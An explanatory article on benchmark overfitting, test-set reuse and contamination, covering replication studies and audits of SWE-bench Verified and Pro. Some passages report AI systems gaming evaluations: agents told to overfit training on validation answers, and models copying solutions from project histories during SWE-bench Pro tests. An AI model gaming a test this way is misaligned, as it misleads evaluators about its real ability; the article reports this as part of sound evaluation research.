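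An inflated score does a user no harm if the model behind it is still the best one available. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examined how often tuning leads developers to a worse model. The study reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies, excluding those in which tuning had hardly helped, and looked for cases in which the final choice did worse on separate test data than a choice it had replaced. This did not happen in about 60% of the remaining runs, but in about 10% the final choice was no better than the first configuration tried. That last rate varied widely between studies and was above 15% in two of them. The researchers are most concerned about small datasets, where validation scores are noisiest.

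### Why real teams overfit so little

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several explanations for these mild results and tests one of them. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that the models people submit are very similar. If two models agree on 95% of the examples, their scores can differ only because of the other 5%, so a team that tries both learns little about the hidden answers. Two sets of coin flips agree on only about half the examples, so an attacker learns something new from each.

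Feldman and colleagues, also in 2019, argued that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when each question has more possible answers. Someone who learns that their answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong knows the right one, while a wrong answer among ImageNet's 1,000 categories leaves 999 possibilities. This helps to explain why image benchmarks have remained reliable despite repeated use, but it gives no reason to expect the same of tests with two possible answers.

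Blum and Hardt suggested that careful researchers act like the Ladder without meaning to. Someone who ignores small changes in the score and builds only on clear improvements over the previous best will fit little of the test set's noise.

Bertran and colleagues tested the explanation that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a way of preparing the data. Suppose a competent colleague could rebuild the final model from a message of b bits, using only the training data and general knowledge. There are at most 2^b such messages, so the process could have produced at most 2^b models. The bound for models fixed in advance applies to all of them, however many scores the researcher saw.

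### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

This is hard to test on people because they cannot forget the scores they have seen, whereas an AI agent can start afresh with only a written message. Bertran and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, on eight machine learning tasks, from predicting income with census records to training a small language model.

On each task, an "explorer" agent worked for up to several hundred rounds. In each round it changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a hidden validation set, which stood in for a public test set. The researchers also kept a separate holdout set that no agent could access. Explorers' scores on the validation and holdout sets stayed close on all eight tasks, so ordinary use produced no visible overfitting here either.

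Whenever an explorer reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the explorer's method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). One summary for CIFAR-10 listed the layers of a small neural network, the learning rate and a few other settings. A fresh "reproducer" agent then had to build the model from each summary and the training data. It couldn't see the explorer's code or any validation scores, and it was told not to tune the model.

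With 32-token messages, the reproducers matched the explorers at 38 of 41 checkpoints, failing only at three on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers that received a blank message did only about as well as an explorer's first attempt, so the messages carried useful information. One language-modelling method still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at 8.

"Matched" is generous, because a reproducer passed if its score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's. If an explorer had 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a reproducer with 89.3% would have passed, but leading teams in a contest are usually much closer to each other than that. The experiment supports the view that most of a model's performance comes from choices that fit in a short message. The last half point of accuracy, which may decide who wins, could still come from fitting the test set.

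The mathematical guarantee for these messages is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message and 5,000 validation examples, the bound allows an error of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the messages use a much narrower technical shorthand.

A second experiment gave better guarantees by restricting what the explorer could see. After each submission, it learned only whether the new model had beaten its previous best, which is one bit and less than the Ladder provides. On all eight tasks, the explorers did at least as well on the holdout set as those that had received full scores. The researchers allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. About 14 million sequences of feedback can lead to a seventh improvement, and each leads to one particular model, so the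 bound for fixed models applies. On the five classification tasks, the 95% margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples with the answers. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10. The agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

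If short descriptions explain why methods generalise, gains from overfitting should be impossible to reproduce from a short message. Agents trying to reproduce the results from messages of up to 128 tokens, four times the smallest limit in the main experiment, fell short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A short message can tell an agent to train on the validation answers, but the agent can't do that without having the answers.

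Organisers could audit a winning model the same way, by checking whether someone else can rebuild it from a brief description. This would catch gross cheating like that in this experiment, but it would probably miss a team that had gained half a point from hundreds of public scores, because the 10% and 5% thresholds are not sensitive to such small effects. The agents may also have known something about these public datasets from Claude's original training, and the length of a message does not measure that knowledge.

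### Leaderboards with many scores

Acting only on clear improvements protects a leaderboard when there is one score to improve. But many language-model leaderboards report results on several tasks, and users care about those tasks to different degrees. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection can fail in this case.

Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the second has 0.4 on both, and the third has 0.9 and 0.1. The first model is best for a user who needs only the first task, the second for a user who needs both equally, and the third for a user who needs only the second task. A leaderboard that serves all these users has to report all three models, and developers learn more about the test set from every report. The number of models that become best in turn, each for a different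 user, can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

Allouah and Duchi work out how large a test set must be to keep the best scores accurate for every weighting of the tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, the required size grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows like √k. Going from 100 submissions to a million triples log k but multiplies √k by 100. The problem remains even if the leaderboard lists only the best model for each weighting, without scores.

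They also ran an attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. It resembled the coin-flip attack, but each submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two existing language models, chosen at random. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, then combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's results on each task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

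The final router should not have won, and it never ranked first on held-out questions. On the reused questions, averaged across the benchmarks, it ranked first in 95% of trials with task-by-task feedback and in 49% with overall records. The gap was largest on HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten tasks, where the figures were 99% and 1%.

Ordinary developers do not submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into this problem. But their result weakens the case that the reassuring findings from Kaggle contests, which use a single score, also apply to leaderboards that publish a dozen.

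### ARC's 100 hidden tasks

The risk is easier to see when many teams share a very small test set for years. ARC is the abstract reasoning test behind the ARC Prize contests. Each task in its first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The organisers reused the same 100 hidden tasks in successive contests, during which they reported roughly 10,000 scores to participants. They call this set private, but unlike a private test set on Kaggle, it gave participants feedback before the contest was over.

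With only 100 tasks, even the most favourable theory gives little assurance. If all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the 95% margin would be about 25 points. For entries that depend on earlier scores, the bound √(k/n) is 10, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

Coin flips would not work here, because each answer is a whole grid and a random grid is almost never right. Overfitting would more likely come from the choice of methods. Suppose a team adds a rule for completing symmetrical patterns to its program and its score rises from 40 to 41. The team has learned that one of the hidden tasks probably involves symmetry, and it will keep the rule. If it later publishes its program, other teams can start from rules that were chosen partly for their scores on these tasks. After several contests, the best programs could suit the 100 hidden tasks better than new ones,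 even though nobody had cheated or seen the hidden tasks.

Repeated scores on the same test set gave entrants a chance to tune their programs to it, but the number of scores cannot show how much this raised their results. Measuring that would require running the same programs on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

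## What happens to scores and rankings on fresh test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, scores should fall on the new ones, and the most heavily tuned models should lose the most.

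### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The original CIFAR-10 images came from a larger collection called Tiny Images. The researchers drew new images from the same collection and matched the mix of search keywords within each of the ten categories. Paid students had checked the original labels, so two of the researchers, both graduate students, checked the new ones using the same instructions. The new test set has 2,000 images.

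For ImageNet, the team gathered candidate photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and the name of a category, such as goldfish, and clicked on every image that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who clicked on it is called its selection frequency.

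The grids also included some original ImageNet images, which let the researchers estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original category. They then picked ten new images per category to match that distribution, 10,000 in all. For example, if 30% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency above 0.8, three of the ten new ones would too.

The models covered about a decade of research, from methods older than deep convolutional networks to the best systems of 2018. All of them did worse on the new images. Accuracy on a model's first guess fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. When models could make five guesses, as in the old yearly ImageNet challenge, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

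The order of the models hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 leader stayed first. The ImageNet leader slipped to third, and the model that replaced it had been fourth, only 0.4 points behind. AlexNet, the Toronto team's winning network from 2012, ranked 64th on both sets. A straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

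For two ImageNet models with 70% and 80% accuracy on the original test set, the formula predicts 57.5% and 68.6% on the new images, so a lead of 10 points grows to 11.1. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes, 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, are both above 1.

### What the slope rules out

Let S be the old test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. The rise in a model's loss, L, is the sum of three parts:

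L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how far tuning has pushed the old test loss below the population loss. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any difference between the two sources. The third is sampling error in the new test set, the only one that is easy to calculate. With 10,000 images, chance moves an accuracy by at most about 1 point either way at 95% confidence, and by about 2 points at 99.99%, so it can't explain a fall of 11 points.

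A single model's scores cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but scores from a long series of models can help. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. If adaptive overfitting had produced their progress, each extra point on the old test would have come with less than a point on the new one, giving a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1, which agrees with the small effects in the Kaggle contests. Sculley and colleagues recall that they were "deeply surprised" to learn how little harm so much test-set reuse had done.

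Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. If overfitting lowered every model's score by the same number of points, the whole line would drop without changing its slope.

A slope of 1 is also the wrong standard if the new images are harder, because a harder test spreads out high scores even when nobody has overfitted. The researchers' own simple model of the data shows why. Each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. The model works with accuracies converted to positions on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every model's converted score should fall by the same amount. Applied to some of the published accuracies, the conversion gives these results:

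| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points | Fall on the bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
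| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the converted fall is nearly the same for the best model as for the weakest. Slightly harder images would therefore produce a slope of about 1.7 by themselves, so the slope is poor evidence that better models are more robust. But the constant fall is also evidence against adaptive overfitting, which should have made the fall larger for later models. On ImageNet, the converted fall is a little larger for the best model than for AlexNet. If extra tuning caused all of that difference, it would account for about 1.5 points of accuracy, but noise or a wider range of difficulty in the new images could also explain the difference.

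### A dispute over the harder images

To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One set used images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points instead of 11.8. The other used the ten most-selected images in each category, and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three new sets, and workers selected the average image in each more than 70% of the time. Yet scores differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets, about the same as the range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The researchers concluded that image classifiers still can't reliably classify slightly harder images.

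Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute much of the drop to the matching procedure, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. The paper illustrates the consequence with coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads and every coin in another is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they'll land heads only half the time from then on.

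ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr pool contained many unclear ones. If workers clicked on an image from each source 75% of the time, the Flickr image was more likely to owe its score to luck. This effect, known as the winner's curse, made the new set harder than its statistics suggested. In a simplified version of the process with n workers per image and a constant c that describes the pool, a fraction n/(n + c) of the new set matches ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and c = 4, the value in the researchers' illustration, 29% of the new set would resemble the unfiltered pool.

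Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers to judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set. The first measurement had put the new set two points ahead. They also reanalyzed the original workers' judgments, in case their own workers had behaved differently. When they matched images using five of those judgments instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were making the new set harder.

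They then estimated how models would score if the true selection frequencies matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40 judgments cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgments contain some noise, and a statistical model that allowed for it cut the gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. After the correction, there is no clear sign that improvements on the original test set become either larger or smaller on the new images.

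Nobody knows what accounts for the remaining 3.6 points. The correction doesn't account for some workers clicking more readily than others. ImageNet's images had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only the second. Adaptive overfitting may also contribute, because the method can't separate it from other differences between the two sources. The critique doesn't apply to the drop on CIFAR-10, because the researchers didn't use selection frequencies to choose those images.

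Labels add to the uncertainty because many photographs show several objects, but the usual score accepts only one answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and found that scores were roughly 6 to 14 points lower on the new set. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points. They attribute much of the original drop to pictures with several valid labels, which made up 48% of the new set and 16% of the old one. However, different teams had relabelled the two sets, so those percentages are hard to compare. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) annotated the old set again and found that 33.3% of its pictures had several valid labels.

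Volkov and colleagues also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Such errors matter most for the images that every model gets wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) looked at images that 66 classifiers all got wrong and found that the label was incorrect for 61% of them in the old set and 67% in the new one.

### Replications with digits, questions and names

A cleaner experiment would take its new examples from the same pool as the old ones. Yadav and Bottou came close to this in *Cold Case* (2019) with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 by working out how the creators had processed the original scans.

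An early convolutional network misread 0.82% of the released digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The best model's error rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32%, and it stayed in first place. The models ranked almost the same on both sets, and no method's error rate rose by much more than 0.4 percentage points. This comparison is the nearest available test of the constant loss that the ImageNet study couldn't rule out, and the loss is small. Some of it may not be overfitting, because only 48 people wrote nearly half of the released digits, and another group's handwriting could be harder to read.

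Language benchmarks gave similar results when the source of the text stayed the same. In SQuAD, a program reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how far those words overlap with human answers. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, as their developers had submitted them, on a new set of Wikipedia passages. Scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average. The slope of new scores against old ones was 0.92. Overfitting would predict a slope below 1, but this one would only reduce a 20-point lead to 18.4. Miller and colleagues saw no evidence of overfitting, because the new scores rose in a straight line with the old ones instead of levelling off among the top models.

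The researchers then kept the procedure and changed only the kind of text. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores fell by at most 3 points. For these models, a new kind of text lowered scores far more than years of test reuse did. The old scores also predicted the new ones slightly less well, explaining 99% of the variation on Wikipedia but 89% on Amazon reviews.

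Time can have a similar effect. CoNLL-2003 is a benchmark for finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, and its test articles date from 1996. For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) labelled Reuters articles from December 2020 in the same way. Of the 21 systems they tested, one lost 20% of its score, while a few gained about 1%. On average, each extra point on the original test went with 2.73 extra points on the new one.

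To check for overfitting, Liu and Ritter divided the original articles into new training and test sets and retrained the models. Most scored higher on the new test set than on the official one, but the researchers tried only one split, which may have been easy. They also retrained part of an older system, ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of news mostly from 2007 to 2011. Its drop in score on the 2020 articles shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%, so outdated training text seems to have caused most of the original drop.

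In this case the ranking changed too. One system based on T5, a large language model, rose 11 places. Several systems that used older methods of representing text fell six to eight places, though they had scored very well on the 1996 articles.

### How far the order holds

Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason why rankings outlast scores. Models tested on the same examples tend to make many of the same errors, so the difference between two scores is more certain than either score alone. Suppose one model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and another misclassifies 170, with 160 errors in common. The first model then makes 40 errors that the second avoids, and the second makes 10 that the first avoids. That is enough to call the first model worse at 95% confidence, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. The first model's own error rate is much less certain. After only 50 experiments,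 the interval around 2% already extends half a percentage point in each direction, so it includes 1.7%. The calculation assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance, so it overstates certainty when they tune models in response to earlier scores.

Pairing preserves the ranking only if new data affects the competing models in similar ways. Models trained on different data may be affected differently, as the name-finding systems were. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites evidence that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. It also claims that accuracy figures are "essentially meaningless", which goes too far, since the best CIFAR-10 model still got 95.5% of the new images right.

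Changing a test set's labels can also favour one type of model. The corrected ImageNet labels from Volkov and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points for conventional classifiers, but by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. Among language models, *VeRA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between model rankings on original competition mathematics problems and on fresh variants, yet one model fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

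When programs have nearly equal scores, their ranking can easily change on new data, even if the programs are very similar. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI coding agents improved a prediction program using flight data from 2006. The improvement held on other flights from 2006, so the agents had not merely fitted the examples they tuned on, but only about a third of it remained on flights from 2007. Among programs that the same agent and language model produced, the rank correlation between the two years was just 0.38.

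Most of the evidence that model rankings carry over to fresh test sets comes from a few famous benchmarks. *HARENA* (2026), for example, found no study of human activity recognition from motion sensors that had measured benchmark overfitting. Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks, but does not extend this to leaderboards that combine many tasks. If one model clearly beats others of its type at a single task, it will probably beat them again on a fresh test of that task, though perhaps with a much lower score.

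## Test questions in the training data and training for the test

Most of the image classifiers in those replications were trained on the benchmark's own training set. Developers of language models rarely list all the web text they train on, so outsiders can't confirm that it excludes the test. The text may include test questions, close copies of them or pages that discuss the answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

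Keeping a test set private does not fully solve the problem. The questions may come from a public source that was already in the training text. In SWE-bench, for example, a model must fix a bug in a program without seeing the tests that check its work, but the tasks come from public projects on GitHub, where anyone can look up the original fix. Private questions can also leak when researchers send them to a company's servers to test a model. Even if no question leaks, developers who know what a test is like can train a model on thousands of similar questions.

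### Copies, variants and practice

A simple formula shows what exact copies do to a score. Suppose a model can recall the answers to a share c of the test questions, and answers the rest with the accuracy a that it would have on fresh ones. Its score is

c + (1 − c) × a.

With a = 60% and c = 20%, the model scores 68%. A stronger model with a = 90% and the same exposure scores 92%. Equal contamination raises both scores and shrinks the gap from 30 points to 24, but the order stays the same. The order can change when contamination is unequal. For example, the first model's 68% would beat an uncontaminated rival's 65%, even though its own a is only 60%.

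Close variants are test questions with new wording or new numbers, or training examples derived from a benchmark. They help a model less than exact copies, because it still has to adapt a remembered solution, but they are harder to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, cites evidence that paraphrased questions get past filters that look for matching strings of text. Some developers therefore compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar content. Such a check covers only the tasks that developers are adding, so it can't find test questions in the much larger body of text on which the underlying model first trained.

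A developer can also train a model for a test without using any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the phrase "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the evaluation tasks when training a model. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data because popular tests use that format. The researchers do not consider this malpractice. A score raised this way is accurate in the sense that the model would do equally well on new questions of the same kind. But if one model has had more of this training than another, the difference between their scores reflects the training as well as any difference in ability.

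Fresh questions can therefore expose copying, and some of the help from close variants, but they leave the benefit of practice in place.

### Rewriting a school mathematics test

GSM8k is a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a replacement called GSM1k, with 1,205 new problems. Without help from language models, human writers looked at three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one of similar difficulty. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. They then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

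The new ImageNet test set was harder than the original, so GSM1k's difficulty needed checking too. GSM1k seems to be no harder than GSM8k and may be slightly easier. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained only on text from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

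Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error on 1,205 problems is 1.2 points, so a fall of one or two points could easily be chance, but a fall of eight is hard to explain that way. Some lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, also did substantially worse, so a model's place in that ranking partly reflected contamination.

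Zhang and colleagues also calculated how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8k test. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorised questions caused part of the drop, though the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Even the contaminated models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the training data for its largest model alone. The researchers therefore think that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test. If they are right, contamination distorts the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, as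 it does in the formula above.

### The Konwinski Prize

SWE-bench's tasks are public, and the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski wondered how its leaderboard would change if they were not. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), he announced a Kaggle contest with the same kind of task. After teams submitted their programs, the organisers would build the test set from new GitHub issues, which are reports of faults or requests for changes. Entrants had to use open-source code and models with downloadable weights. Konwinski offered $1 million for the first entry to solve 90% of the tasks.

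The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 2025). The winner solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000 (Digital Watch, *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*). Scores on SWE-bench, the older public benchmark, were much higher. The best result was 55% when the prize launched (Semafor, *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*). By about August 2025, the record on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that engineers had checked, was 74.9% (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

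Contamination is not the only explanation for the gap of 47 points or more. The rules excluded any model that its developer offered only through its own servers, although Digital Watch described the result as the score of "top AI models". Entries also had to run on Kaggle's machines, while teams on the public leaderboard could use any commercial model and as much computing power as they could afford. The tasks may also have differed in quality. Three engineers had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, so if the new issues were checked less, more of them may have been impossible to solve.

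To measure how much of the gap comes from using new issues, someone would have to run the winning program on old SWE-bench tasks under the same limits, or run a leading commercial model on the new issues. If the winning program also scored about 7.5% on the old tasks, contamination would explain very little of the gap.

Another Kaggle contest from the same period shows that fresh problems and modest hardware do not always lead to low scores. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company's team won a contest in olympiad-style mathematics by solving 34 of 50 unseen problems. The model had five hours on four small graphics processors, or six minutes per problem. The team had fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion parameters on millions of computer-generated solutions to mathematics problems, and this practice worked on questions that the model could not have memorised. Repairing an unfamiliar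 program is a different task, and the small open models of early 2025 may have been worse at it.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, and recommended that other developers do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests rejected any working fix that didn't include a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for fixes for bugs that the description had left out.

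The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the 84% ceiling could explain much of the slowdown.

A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the name the tests expect. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not clearly ask for. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned that a particular release of the software might have introduced this parameter, and the model decided to add it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, a rough estimate of how much contamination might matter. However, some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, and memorization could also have helped on other tasks.

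OpenAI then tested for memorised material more directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get a target model to reproduce details of the task, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The targets were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when the prompt contained little more than a task's identification number.

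The experiment leaves little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the material. It does not show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but did not count the tasks each model could recall, and a model may solve a task without using what it remembers. The evidence supports the conclusion that a lead of a few points could come from exposure to the tasks. It does not fully support OpenAI's broader conclusion that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development.

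An earlier experiment gave models only the text of an issue, with no information about how the project's files were organised, and asked which file contained the fault. Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) report that models answered correctly for 60–76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers read this as a sign of memorisation. Some of the success may be legitimate, because an issue often names the feature that failed, and a programmer who knew the project well could also guess the file.

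### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249.

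If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken tasks. Those points don't prove memorisation, because some faults make a task easier. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. Other faults make a task harder and give an advantage to a model that has memorised the right details. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required exact names that a model could only have guessed or memorised.

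Some models also found answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Filtering the training data would not prevent this, because the answers were in the files the models received.

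OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models. SWE-rebench instead keeps collecting recent issues, partly to avoid contamination and partly because teams on SWE-bench used very different supporting software. New issues reduce the risk that a model has seen the fix, but they do not make the tests better. The faults in both older benchmarks arose because the tasks came from real projects, where programmers had written tests to check one particular change and had settled many details in conversation. A benchmark that refreshes its tasks every month has the same problem, and its maintainers have less time to find the faults.

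### How practice changes comparisons

Even when a test is sound and its questions are new, scores can mislead if some models were trained more for the test than others. Newer language models seemed to score higher than older ones on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, for the same amount of computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems report that this advantage disappeared after they adjusted for training on the test task. High scores on MMLU had also seemed to emerge only in large models, but after the adjustment, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller size. The researchers argue that one family of models may appear superior to another simply because its developers trained it more on the test task.

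Further training for mathematical reasoning can create the same illusion. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a mathematics model from the Qwen family with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Before testing the models themselves, Wang and Heckel trained each one, including the original, on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for agreeing with the answer it gave most often. The average gap almost vanished. When they trained models on only half of the questions, accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models had not merely fitted the questions they practised on.

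One version, which its developers had trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. This training seems to have taught it something that brief practice could not. Further training can therefore add ability, but a higher score alone does not show that it has.

A researcher testing whether a new training method improves reasoning should discount most of the 27 points, but someone who only wants mathematics problems solved, and won't train the model, benefits from all of them. Lack of practice can also hide a model's ability. Wang and Heckel found that, after practice, models that had at first scored poorly on a set of clinical cases did about as well on them as human doctors.

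### Knowledge-dependent overfitting in ARC

The designers of the ARC puzzles tried to make practice useless by giving each task a different rule and basing the official scores on unpublished tasks. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they now believe this protection has weakened. They argue that if the public and private tasks are too similar, a model trained on enough public material can do well on private tasks it has never seen. They treat this as a new kind of overfitting that depends on the model's knowledge.

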